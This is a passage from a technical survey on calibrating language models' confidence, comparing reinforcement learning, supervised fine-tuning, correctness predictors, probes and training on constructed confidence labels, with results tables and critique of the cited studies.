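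|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.78 | 81.3 / 5.96 | 83.8 / 14.80 | 82.4 / 10.55 |
| OpenBookQA (out-of-domain) | 91.6 / 7.22 | 91.8 / 4.29 | 94.4 / 4.88 | 95.6 / 1.83 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 17.33 | 88.1 / 3.91 | 88.8 / 10.68 | 88.5 / 7.11 |
| XSTest (out-of-domain) | 83.6 / 15.45 | 86.8 / 6.84 | 86.2 / 13.54 | 88.7 / 6.41 |

The added loss lowered GRPO's ECE on every dataset and model size, with little change in accuracy. SFT was still better calibrated on the two training tasks. On the moderation data, with two options and an accuracy of 88.5%, the bias from the uniform target would by itself account for about 5.8 of the remaining 7.11 points of ECE.

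Isotonic regression, which takes little compute, works at least as well as the new loss in-domain. With it, plain GRPO had ECEs of 4.80%, 4.85% and 4.07% on the moderation data for the three model sizes, while the new loss alone had 8.67%, 7.11% and 7.11%. Combining the two gave the lowest ECEs, 2.80% to 3.78%. The correction transferred unevenly to XSTest, where plain GRPO with isotonic regression had an ECE of 12.82% for the smallest model and 1.62% for the largest. All of these ECEs are probably a little too low, because Yaldiz and colleagues used the test set to pick the best checkpoint of each run.

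### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues at Amazon propose a short round of SFT as the last stage of training. Their main experiment starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already trained with GRPO, and trains three copies on the same data, one each with SFT, more GRPO, and DPO. The data contain 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. Four are classification tasks, where the confidence is the rescaled probability of the label. The other three, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents, require free-text answers. For these, the model answers first and is then asked whether its answer is correct, and the confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

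For the free-text tasks, Xie and colleagues use self-distillation, sampling solutions from the model itself and keeping the first one that reaches the right answer. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, because those solutions are written in a different style from the model's own. Training on self-distilled solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. To train the "Yes" or "No" judgment, they mix correct and incorrect samples.

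| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

On the four classification tasks alone, SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.165 to 0.022 while raising accuracy from 82% to 89%, which is further evidence that calibration and accuracy need not conflict. The change is clearest among less confident answers. In the second-lowest tenth of BoolQ answers by confidence, the original model had a mean confidence of 1.000 but an accuracy of 64.5%. After SFT, the corresponding tenth had a mean confidence of 0.755 and an accuracy of 75.2%. SFT also raised AUROC, which fitting a temperature would not be expected to improve.

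In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GRPO and DPO both ended with a lower ECE than the original model, so the conclusion that these methods degrade calibration is stronger than their results support. Confidence stayed near 1 while accuracy rose, which narrowed the gap between them without making the confidence more informative. Only DPO lowered the AUROC. Its rejected examples were random wrong labels or, for free-text tasks, empty strings, and better-chosen pairs might have given a different result.

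The amount of training probably helps SFT succeed. In 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, the model saw the data about one and a half times, so it had little opportunity for the memorization that makes models trained with cross-entropy overconfident. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on small labeled datasets produces overconfidence. Anyone who uses this method with less data and more epochs should track ECE on held-out questions during training.

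Fine-tuning can give a system that acts on a model's confidence a usable threshold. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its confidence was below a cutoff. As they raised the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's share of lookups rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidences fell between those values. After SFT, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a cutoff of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.75 of the 19.75 percentage points it would have gained by always looking them up. However, the training and test questions all came from the same seven benchmarks, so a cutoff chosen this way would need to be tested again on other kinds of questions.

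## Training a predictor of the model's own correctness

Fine-tuning on answer letters needs a fixed list of options. When the answers are free text, researchers can instead train a predictor of whether the model's answer is right and use its output as the confidence. Most of these methods do not change the model's answers and follow the same steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer them, once or many times each.
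2. Grade every answer, which gives it a correctness label $y$ of 1 or 0.
3. Give the predictor the question, and usually the answer, as input. Its output $c$ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Train the predictor to minimize the cross-entropy between its output and the label.

The predictor can learn to output a confidence of 0.7 even though every label is 0 or 1. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 samples and the predictor can't tell the right samples from the wrong ones. It must then give all ten the same confidence, and because cross-entropy is strictly proper, the average loss is lowest at 0.7. Predictors usually compute the confidence $c$ by applying the logistic function to a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is $c - y$, where $y$ is the label. At a confidence of 0.9, each of the seven right answers contributes 0.1 toward raising the score,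 and each of the three wrong ones contributes 0.9 toward lowering it. The totals are 0.7 and 2.7, so the confidence falls. At 0.7 both totals are 2.1, and the confidence stops changing.

The predictor's input determines which answers it can tell apart. If seven of ten sampled answers to a question are correct, a predictor that receives only the question, like P(IK), can at best assign 0.7 to all ten. One that also receives the answer, like P(True), can assign higher probabilities to the correct ones. The question-only predictor can't help choose between two answers to the same question, but a program can run it before the model answers, for example to decide whether to look up documents first.

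### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, uses a language model without further training to predict whether a given answer is correct. They applied it to answers sampled from their own models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and Python programming. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5 with no worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them improved the results further on the short-answer tasks, but helped less with mathematics and code.

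P(IK) requires training, so Kadavath and colleagues added an output head to the model and fine-tuned the two together. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled 1 and 10 labeled 0, so the loss was lowest at a confidence of two thirds. They applied the loss only at the last token of the question. They also considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain on new tasks, so they kept the output head.

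On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151, and its confidence closely matched the share of sampled answers that were correct. The AUROC is computed over questions, counting a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC over single answers. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source document or a correct hint, although the training questions contained neither. However, models trained only on trivia were often badly calibrated on other tasks, and were mostly underconfident.

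The name "I know" slightly overstates what P(IK) measures. In a counterexample that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could reach a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random. The prediction would be accurate, but it would reflect how easy the question is rather than any particular knowledge.

### Hidden states or plain text as input

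Tuning a whole model to produce one number takes a lot of computation. A probe avoids this by leaving the model frozen and training only a small network on its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Azaria and Mitchell introduced the best-known probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as having three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five epochs without tuning any settings. They used OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and trained separate probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 to find which had the clearest signal. Each layer outputs 4,096 numbers, so a probe has about 1.1 million weights, less than a five-thousandth of the model.

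Their training data were true and false statements on six topics, with one topic held out for testing each time. The probe was therefore trained to detect whether a given statement is true, which is not quite the same as whether the model's own answer is right. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe failed on negated statements when it was trained only on affirmative ones, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond them.

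*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, which trains a separate language model that receives only text. Because APRICOT doesn't need hidden states, which are available only to someone who runs the model, it also works for closed models such as GPT-3.5. It needs only one answer per question. The simpler training target is the correctness label. The alternative is the original model's accuracy on a group of similar questions, grouped by their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). If the original model answers 35 of 50 similar questions correctly, the target for all 50 is 0.7.

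Group accuracies are less noisy than single labels, but a predictor trained on them learns only which kinds of question are hard for the model, not how to spot a wrong answer to an easy one. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues report that APRICOT was more reliable than stated confidence. They recommend single labels when there are too few questions to group or no good embedding model. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which includes this work, notes that the method also depends on a clear notion of correctness, which tasks such as summarization and translation lack.

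### Calibration-tuning

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared several such predictors on the same data and developed a procedure for training the strongest. They presented an earlier version, *Calibration-Tuning*, at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing in March 2024, and the later paper uses that title as the name of the procedure. P(True) prompts a model to judge whether an answer is correct, and calibration-tuning also trains the model to do this. After the question and the answer, a prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence is the probability of "ii" relative to "i".

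The training data consisted of about 20,000 questions sampled from 16 question-answering benchmarks. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and the chat variants of all three. Each model answered with its most probable text. Multiple-choice answers were graded by exact match, and free-text answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training updated only LoRA matrices of rank 8 and ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each. A temperature was then fitted on 2,000 graded answers.

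With these settings the model passes over its data 16 to 18 times, which gives it ample opportunity to memorize labels. Kapoor and colleagues add a penalty that holds the tuned model near the original one. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the tuned model's, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q),$$

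where KL is the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. They compute it on the answer tokens only, multiply it by a weight $\kappa$ and add it to the cross-entropy. They report that using KL alone, in either direction, worked less well.

The penalty lowered ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, averaged over the six models, but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It therefore mainly corrected the size of the confidences and did little to improve the ranking of answers. Without the penalty, the predictor will probably overfit, and its calibration will depend more on the fitted temperature.

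Labels are the main expense in many fields, so Kapoor and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 200 to about 20,000 graded answers. Around 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler baselines on an open-ended version of MMLU, made by removing the answer options. More data further improved both ECE and AUROC, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000 answers.

The quality of the labels deserves as much attention as their number. On five MMLU subjects, the accuracy that GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned to a Llama 2 model differed from the human graders' figure by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 in anatomy and elementary mathematics. The average difference was 4.5 points when GPT-4 did the grading and 16.8 when answers were graded by searching their text for the reference answer. A predictor trained on such labels learns to predict the grader's verdict. If the grader passes 79%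 of answers where people would pass 70%, a perfectly trained predictor will output 0.79, and a test that uses the same grader won't reveal the error. The grader may also disagree with people on more answers than these differences suggest, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

#### How probes compared

Kapoor and colleagues trained three predictors on the same graded answers. The first was a probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell on the last layer of the frozen model. The second used the same output network but added LoRA matrices that could change the hidden states fed into it. The third was the full method, which used both LoRA and the prompt.

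On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe alone beat the untrained baselines. On the open-ended version, good results required training through the model's layers, and LoRA combined with the prompt did best. Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning gave good calibration but separated right from wrong answers poorly. Stated confidence separated them about as well as the weaker trained predictors did, but it remained miscalibrated even after temperature scaling.

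The comparison may somewhat understate how well probes can work. Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had tried five layers. A probe on a middle layer might have closed part of the gap on open-ended questions, though it could not have adapted the hidden states to the task.

The tuned predictor also ranked answers better on programming problems, a task absent from its training data. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 66.2% with an untrained true-or-false prompt to 85.1%, and ECE fell from 70.2% to 21.4%. For each of the other two models tested, AUROC rose by 23 points, but ECE got slightly worse. These numbers are fragile because there were only 62 problems. Llama 2-7B solved two of them (3.2%), so its AUROC of 80.0% depends on how those two correct programs ranked.

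Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use such confidences. In their study, 181 participants answered MMLU questions with the help of Mistral 7B Instruct and saw a confidence beside each of its answers. Participants followed the model more often when a tuned predictor gave a high confidence, and mostly ignored confidences that were random numbers. The confidences helped the weakest participants most but had little effect on average accuracy. Each condition had about 20 people, and Kapoor and colleagues call the result preliminary.

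### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the question

A predictor could score well without using information about the model's own knowledge. It could learn that questions about organic chemistry often go wrong, or it could have learned the right answers itself. Kapoor and colleagues tested the first possibility by training a predictor on the same questions and correctness labels but replacing the model's answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. This predictor did about as well as the frozen probe and clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore explains part of the performance, but the full method also evaluates the answer.

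Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the answering model, did about as well as the probe on open-ended MMLU. There is therefore little evidence, at least for the last layer, that a probe uses information available only inside the model.

Researchers dispute whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, when trained on Llama 2-7B's graded answers, predicted their correctness better than Llama 2-7B did. Kadavath and colleagues had compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's. These results are compatible because Mistral 7B is the stronger model. A stronger model can often identify a wrong answer because it can produce the right one. An experiment therefore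 has to match the models' abilities to isolate self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tried to do this, and the advantage they found was small.

Given a set of graded answers, a developer can use a predictor built on a strong open model to supply confidences for a closed one. But the weaker the predictor is relative to the answering model, the less it can judge the answers themselves and the more it relies on how hard the question looks.

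### A confidence outside the model's text

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) object that all such methods separate confidence estimation from text generation. They argue that even if the confidence estimate is accurate, the model depends on an added mechanism and has not learned to express doubt. They propose using reinforcement learning to train the model to state its confidence instead. Their experiments also include some of the strongest results for the approach they criticize.

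This method adapts Azaria and Mitchell's probe to the model's own answers. Each model answered the TriviaQA training questions, and the probe was trained for four epochs on layer 24 activations, labeled by whether each answer was correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.0189, the lowest of the eleven methods compared. The table compares the probe with the untrained model's stated confidence. The two used different prompts, so their accuracies also differ.

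| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Accuracy, stated | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.019 | 0.586 | 0.817 | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.015 | 0.677 | 0.850 | 66.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.798 | 41.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.582 | 0.874 | 52.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.030 | 0.562 | 0.869 | 66.9% | 64.6% |

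The probe also had a lower ECE than the reinforcement-learning method for all five models, though the reinforcement-learning method had a higher AUROC for four of them. The two methods used different prompts, which makes the comparison less clean. Qwen-2.5-3B was right 25.4% of the time with the probe's prompt and about 42% of the time with the prompt that asked for a confidence, so the methods were evaluated on different sets of answers.

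A low in-domain ECE is also easier to achieve than a higher AUROC. Platt scaling, the logistic regression described earlier, is also a predictor of correctness trained with the same cross-entropy, but it has only one input and two parameters. For Llama-3-8B, the average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.780 but an ECE of 0.316. Fitting a curve to it on graded TriviaQA answers would probably have removed most of that error, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not try it. The probe also raised AUROC from 0.780 to 0.817, which such a fit could not do. That matches, within the margin of error, the 0.821 they got from comparing ten sampled answers, and it takes a small fraction of the compute.

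The probe did less well on QAMPARI, where a question has several answers and each needs its own confidence, with an ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.648. On datasets it had not been trained on, its ranking of answers was close to chance. Within its domain, it is still a strong baseline that new methods should have to match. Damani and colleagues also compare their reinforcement-learning method with trained classifiers.

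The objection is strongest when a person reads only the model's text. A chatbot can write "I am certain" while its probe outputs 0.3, and nothing in the training discourages this. The model also can't use the confidence in its later reasoning unless a program puts the number into its context. Neither problem arises if the confidence goes to software that decides whether to accept an answer or send it to a person, and software can process a separate number more easily than one inside the text.

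In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used a predictor to control how confidently a chatbot phrased its answers. They trained a calibrator to estimate the probability that the chatbot's answer was correct. They then mapped the estimate to control tokens, special inputs that the chatbot had learned to associate with more or less confident phrasing, and the chatbot wrote an answer with the corresponding level of confidence.

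Human raters judged which answers sounded confident and which were right. Of the confident-sounding answers, 13.7% were right without the calibrator and 38.9% with it. Making the chatbot hedge every time raised the share to only 22.2%, so the calibrator did more than make the chatbot generally cautious. The chatbot's overall accuracy stayed at about 5%. Three in five of its confident answers were still wrong with the calibrator, which reflects the limits of 2020 chatbots as much as those of the method.

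Calibration-tuning falls between a probe and a model that states its own confidence, because the confidence score comes from the same network with a small set of added weights. Kapoor and colleagues use the original weights to answer and the tuned weights to judge the answer, so a program has to switch between them. They would prefer a single model for both tasks, but training one would change its answers and make the correctness labels outdated.

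## Supervised fine-tuning on constructed confidence labels

Fine-tuning can also train a model to state its confidence as part of its answer. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example needs a target confidence. Researchers can observe whether an answer is right but not the true probability that it is, so they have to construct this target.

The training text has to contain the intended confidence level before training starts, so the correctness label can't simply serve as the text. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of questions it can't distinguish, and the training examples say "Confidence: 100%" after right answers and "Confidence: 0%" after wrong ones. The model learns to write "100%" with a probability of 0.7, so always picking the most probable token will produce "100%" every time. A predictor with a numerical output would instead settle at 0.7.

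Most methods follow these steps.

1. Have the model answer each training question, often ten times with random sampling.
2. Grade the answers against the known one, or compare them with each other.
3. Turn the result into a number, a phrase or a mark. Seven right answers out of ten become "70%".
4. Append it to an answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on these texts with cross-entropy, either on the whole response or on the confidence alone.

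### The first experiment, with GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced the approach with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks that range from addition to naming a prime number below a given limit. They divided the tasks into sub-tasks by digit count and number format, so that some would be predictably harder for GPT-3 than others.

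The target for a question is GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task $T$ it belongs to,

$$\hat p_T = \mathbb{E}_{q \in T}[y_q],$$

where $y_q$ is the correctness label of GPT-3's answer to question $q$. Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each sub-task, about 10,000 in all. If GPT-3 got 59 of the 100 right, each of those questions, followed by GPT-3's own answer, had "59%" as its target. The answers stayed fixed, and only the confidence was new.

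Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such targets can be wrong for individual questions. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Because of the same problem, they stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when the model was still moving closer to its targets but its squared error on individual answers had stopped improving.

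The training questions covered addition, subtraction and related tasks, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. Questions in one test set, Multi-answer, had several correct answers, and median accuracy was 65%, so a calibrated model had to be much more confident there than in training. The other test set, Multiply-divide, was somewhat harder than the training set. The table gives the Brier score and a version of ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin, both multiplied by 100. The constant is the single confidence value that gives the best Brier score on the training set.

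| Form of confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, ECE | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated word, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

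Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well to both test sets. The Multi-answer results support this, but on Multiply-divide the stated number did worst on both metrics, and its ECE was more than twice that of the constant baseline. They also compared the stated words with a logistic regression on simple features like the number of digits and the operator. The regression's Brier score was clearly worse on Multiply-divide (17.7) but almost as good on Multi-answer (29.7), so Multiply-divide gives stronger evidence than Multi-answer that GPT-3 had learned more than surface signs of difficulty.

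The five confidence words were names, such as "john" and "sam", each standing for a range of probabilities. They worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that the model learned what each word stood for from the examples and didn't need its ordinary meaning.

Lin and colleagues' main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, as Ulmer and colleagues report in their survey, but later papers often cite the work as a prompting method. Examples are *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). The confusion may come from a side experiment in which Lin and colleagues put up to 50 solved examples in the prompt and got calibration close to that of the fine-tuned model.

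### Where the target can come from

Han and colleagues used the model's accuracy on each individual question as the confidence label, instead of its accuracy on that type of question. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained P(IK) on the same quantity, but with an output head instead of text. To measure this accuracy, Han and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question many times while they shuffled the options, changed the option labels and had GPT-3.5 reword the question. They then added the measured accuracy after a correct answer, as in "My confidence is 61.5%". If the model never got a question right, they used a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and left the answer's text out of the loss.

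They tested CuteGPT-13B, a Llama model adapted to Chinese, on two sets of Chinese exam questions, and Llama-2-Chat-13B on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The models' ECEs were between 7.8% and 18.8%, 7 to 12 points lower than with targets computed for groups of similarly difficult questions. Random targets gave ECEs of 22.6% to 27.9%. On datasets absent from training, the ECE was between 20.6% and 22.2%, and the stated confidence was of little practical use. After training on CommonsenseQA, Llama-2 correctly answered 30.6% of all GSM8K questions and 33.6% of those on which it stated a confidence above 55%.

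For questions the model sometimes gets right, Han and colleagues train it only on correct answers, so the training includes no examples of low confidence after a wrong answer to these questions. According to *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), which adds calibrated confidence levels to a model's own sampled answers, including incorrect answers may improve the stated confidence but may also teach the model to give those answers.

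Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require known answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses as its target the share of ten samples that match the most frequent answer. It takes this measure from Xu and colleagues (2024), whose SaySelf method has a supervised first stage of this kind. Free-text answers must be compared by meaning. Entropy over the sampled answers also measures their spread, and semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Ulmer and colleagues also list token probabilities and P(True) as sources of targets.

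The sources can differ widely. For example, a model might answer 70% of questions about capital cities correctly but, when asked for Australia's capital, answer "Sydney" in eight of ten samples and "Canberra" in two.

| Source of the target | Needs known answers | Target for "Sydney" | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the type of question | Yes | 0.7 | Ignores differences within a type |
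| Accuracy over repeated samples | Yes | 0.2 | Gives "Canberra" 0.2 as well |
| Agreement among samples | No | 0.8 | Rewards a repeated mistake |
| Entropy of the samples | Only to convert it to a probability | High | Rewards a repeated mistake |
| Answer probability | No | 0.8 at most | Same, and splits between wordings |

The rate at which random samples agree on an answer estimates the model's total probability for that answer across all its wordings. If a model's answer probabilities are too high after preference training, its samples will therefore also agree too often.

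Models repeat their mistakes often enough to matter. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 TriviaQA questions. All three additional samples repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 and 0.790, while the confidence that the untrained models stated when asked had an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but fine-tuning such models on three-sample agreement could well make their stated confidence worse.

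Accuracy over samples avoids this problem, but it measures how often a randomly sampled answer is right, while many applications use the most probable answer. When seven of ten samples are right, the most probable answer is usually right, so a label of 70% is too low. In the Sydney example, the most probable answer is wrong, so a label of 20% is too high.

"Self-consistency" usually means agreement among samples, but some papers use the term for the share of samples that match the known answer, a measure that requires labels and has different errors.

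### R-Tuning and the sure-or-unsure mark

A "sure" or "unsure" label can come from a single graded answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first has a model answer each training question once. Each training text then contains the question, the correct answer and a prompt asking whether the model is sure it answered from its own knowledge. The text ends with "I am sure" if the model's original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The label thus records whether the model knew the answer before training, although the training text includes the correct answer.

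Zhang and colleagues ranked test answers by combining the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". They scored the ranking by average precision, which rises with overall accuracy as well as with better ranking. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU subjects outside the training set, average precision was 77.4% with their method and 67.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. On new domains in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, their method also scored higher with the 13-billion-parameter model (77.3% against 64.1%) but lower with the 7-billion-parameter model (74.6% against 78.1%).

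On three sets of unanswerable questions, the R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of the time, while conventionally fine-tuned models refused at most 35% of the time. A model that refused every question would score 100% on these sets.

A variant called R-Tuning-U samples ten answers and computes their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q),$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a_j$. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This sorting needs no labels, though the training text still contains the correct answer. It had a higher average precision than the original method in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU. Here "unsure" means "in the less certain half of the training set", which doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

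Zhang and colleagues call the binary mark a limitation and say that a number would be more accurate. Their method is still used to train refusals. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopts it as one of two widely used methods, in a version that trains the model to respond "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' main version instead keeps the answer and adds the mark.

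### Confidence labels that lengthen the reasoning

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, applied graded samples to models that reason before they answer. They sampled ten solutions to each of about 750 GSM8K training problems and rounded the share of right answers to a multiple of 10%. The training text is a solution followed by a question about confidence and the number, and the loss covers only the confidence:

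$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T_c} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

where $T_c$ is the set of token positions in the confidence and its tags. Wrong solutions can therefore appear in the training text without the model learning to reproduce them. The table shows each metric before and after training, with length in tokens.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
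| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 | 227 → 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 | 417 → 559 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.539 → 0.726 | 211 → 293 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 | 250 → 292 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 | 445 → 478 |
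| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.541 → 0.616 | 106 → 115 |

The outputs grew longer even though no loss was applied to the reasoning. On GSM8K, about 20% of the trained Llama model's outputs contained self-checks such as "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before training, as judged by GPT-4.1. The longest outputs had the lowest stated confidence. The reasoning may have changed because it shares LoRA weights with the confidence, so training one can alter the other. Zhang and colleagues had similarly suggested that in R-Tuning, learning to predict the final mark changes the hidden states that also produce the answer.

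When the confidence labels were random, accuracy on GSM8K was 2.1 points lower than with the full method and outputs were 49 tokens shorter, so most of the gains in accuracy and length disappeared. But ECE rose by only 0.05, to about 0.11, roughly half the untrained model's 0.21. Labels unrelated to the question can lower ECE by bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned which of its answers are unreliable, though AUROC barely rose for Qwen on MATH-500.

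Jang and colleagues also had the model state its confidence before reasoning and try another approach when that confidence was low. Accuracy rose in each of the four lowest confidence groups, which together hold 226 questions, and the gains add up to about 8 points over the whole test set. Some of this gain only recovers lost accuracy, because models that stated their confidence first were less accurate than the untrained model. The work, presented as a workshop poster, covers two small models.

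*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* later tested a similar method on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with less success. The pre-registered version failed, partly because a filter on the training questions had removed the low-confidence examples. Without the filter, the model learned to state only 5% or 95%. On 84.6% of the training questions, either all or none of the model's ten samples were correct, and cross-entropy on text favors the most common label over the average one, which may explain the result. On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points.

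Averaging the possible confidence values, weighted by their token probabilities, can recover intermediate values. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the ECE of the stated numbers on Multi-answer from 16.4 to 14.6.

### Training hedged sentences

Tao and colleagues used the same approach to train a model to hedge in ordinary language. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and sorted the questions into five levels by the semantic entropy of the answers. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sentences for each level, ranging from plain statements to refusals. With forty sentences per question, they had 8,000 training examples, which they used for three epochs of LoRA training on two consumer graphics cards.

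Tao and colleagues trained a small model to score hedges by mapping a sentence to a confidence. Its estimates had a root mean squared error of about 7 points on a 100-point scale against the average human rating, compared with 14 for GPT-5.

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain question | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
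| Original, told to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Fine-tuned, plain question | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

The gain is large on NQ-Open, a set of search-engine questions outside the training data. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, the fine-tuned model remained severely overconfident, and telling the original model to hedge worked better. The ECE excludes questions the model declined to answer, so the rows may cover different questions, and a model can lower its ECE by declining more often.

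Another problem is that Tao and colleagues prompted the stronger models with the correct answer, so every training sentence that gives an answer gives the correct one, even when Qwen's own answers were wrong. If Qwen had given the same false answer ten times, the low entropy of its answers would have produced a training sentence that confidently stated a fact Qwen didn't know.

### Entropy as a reward

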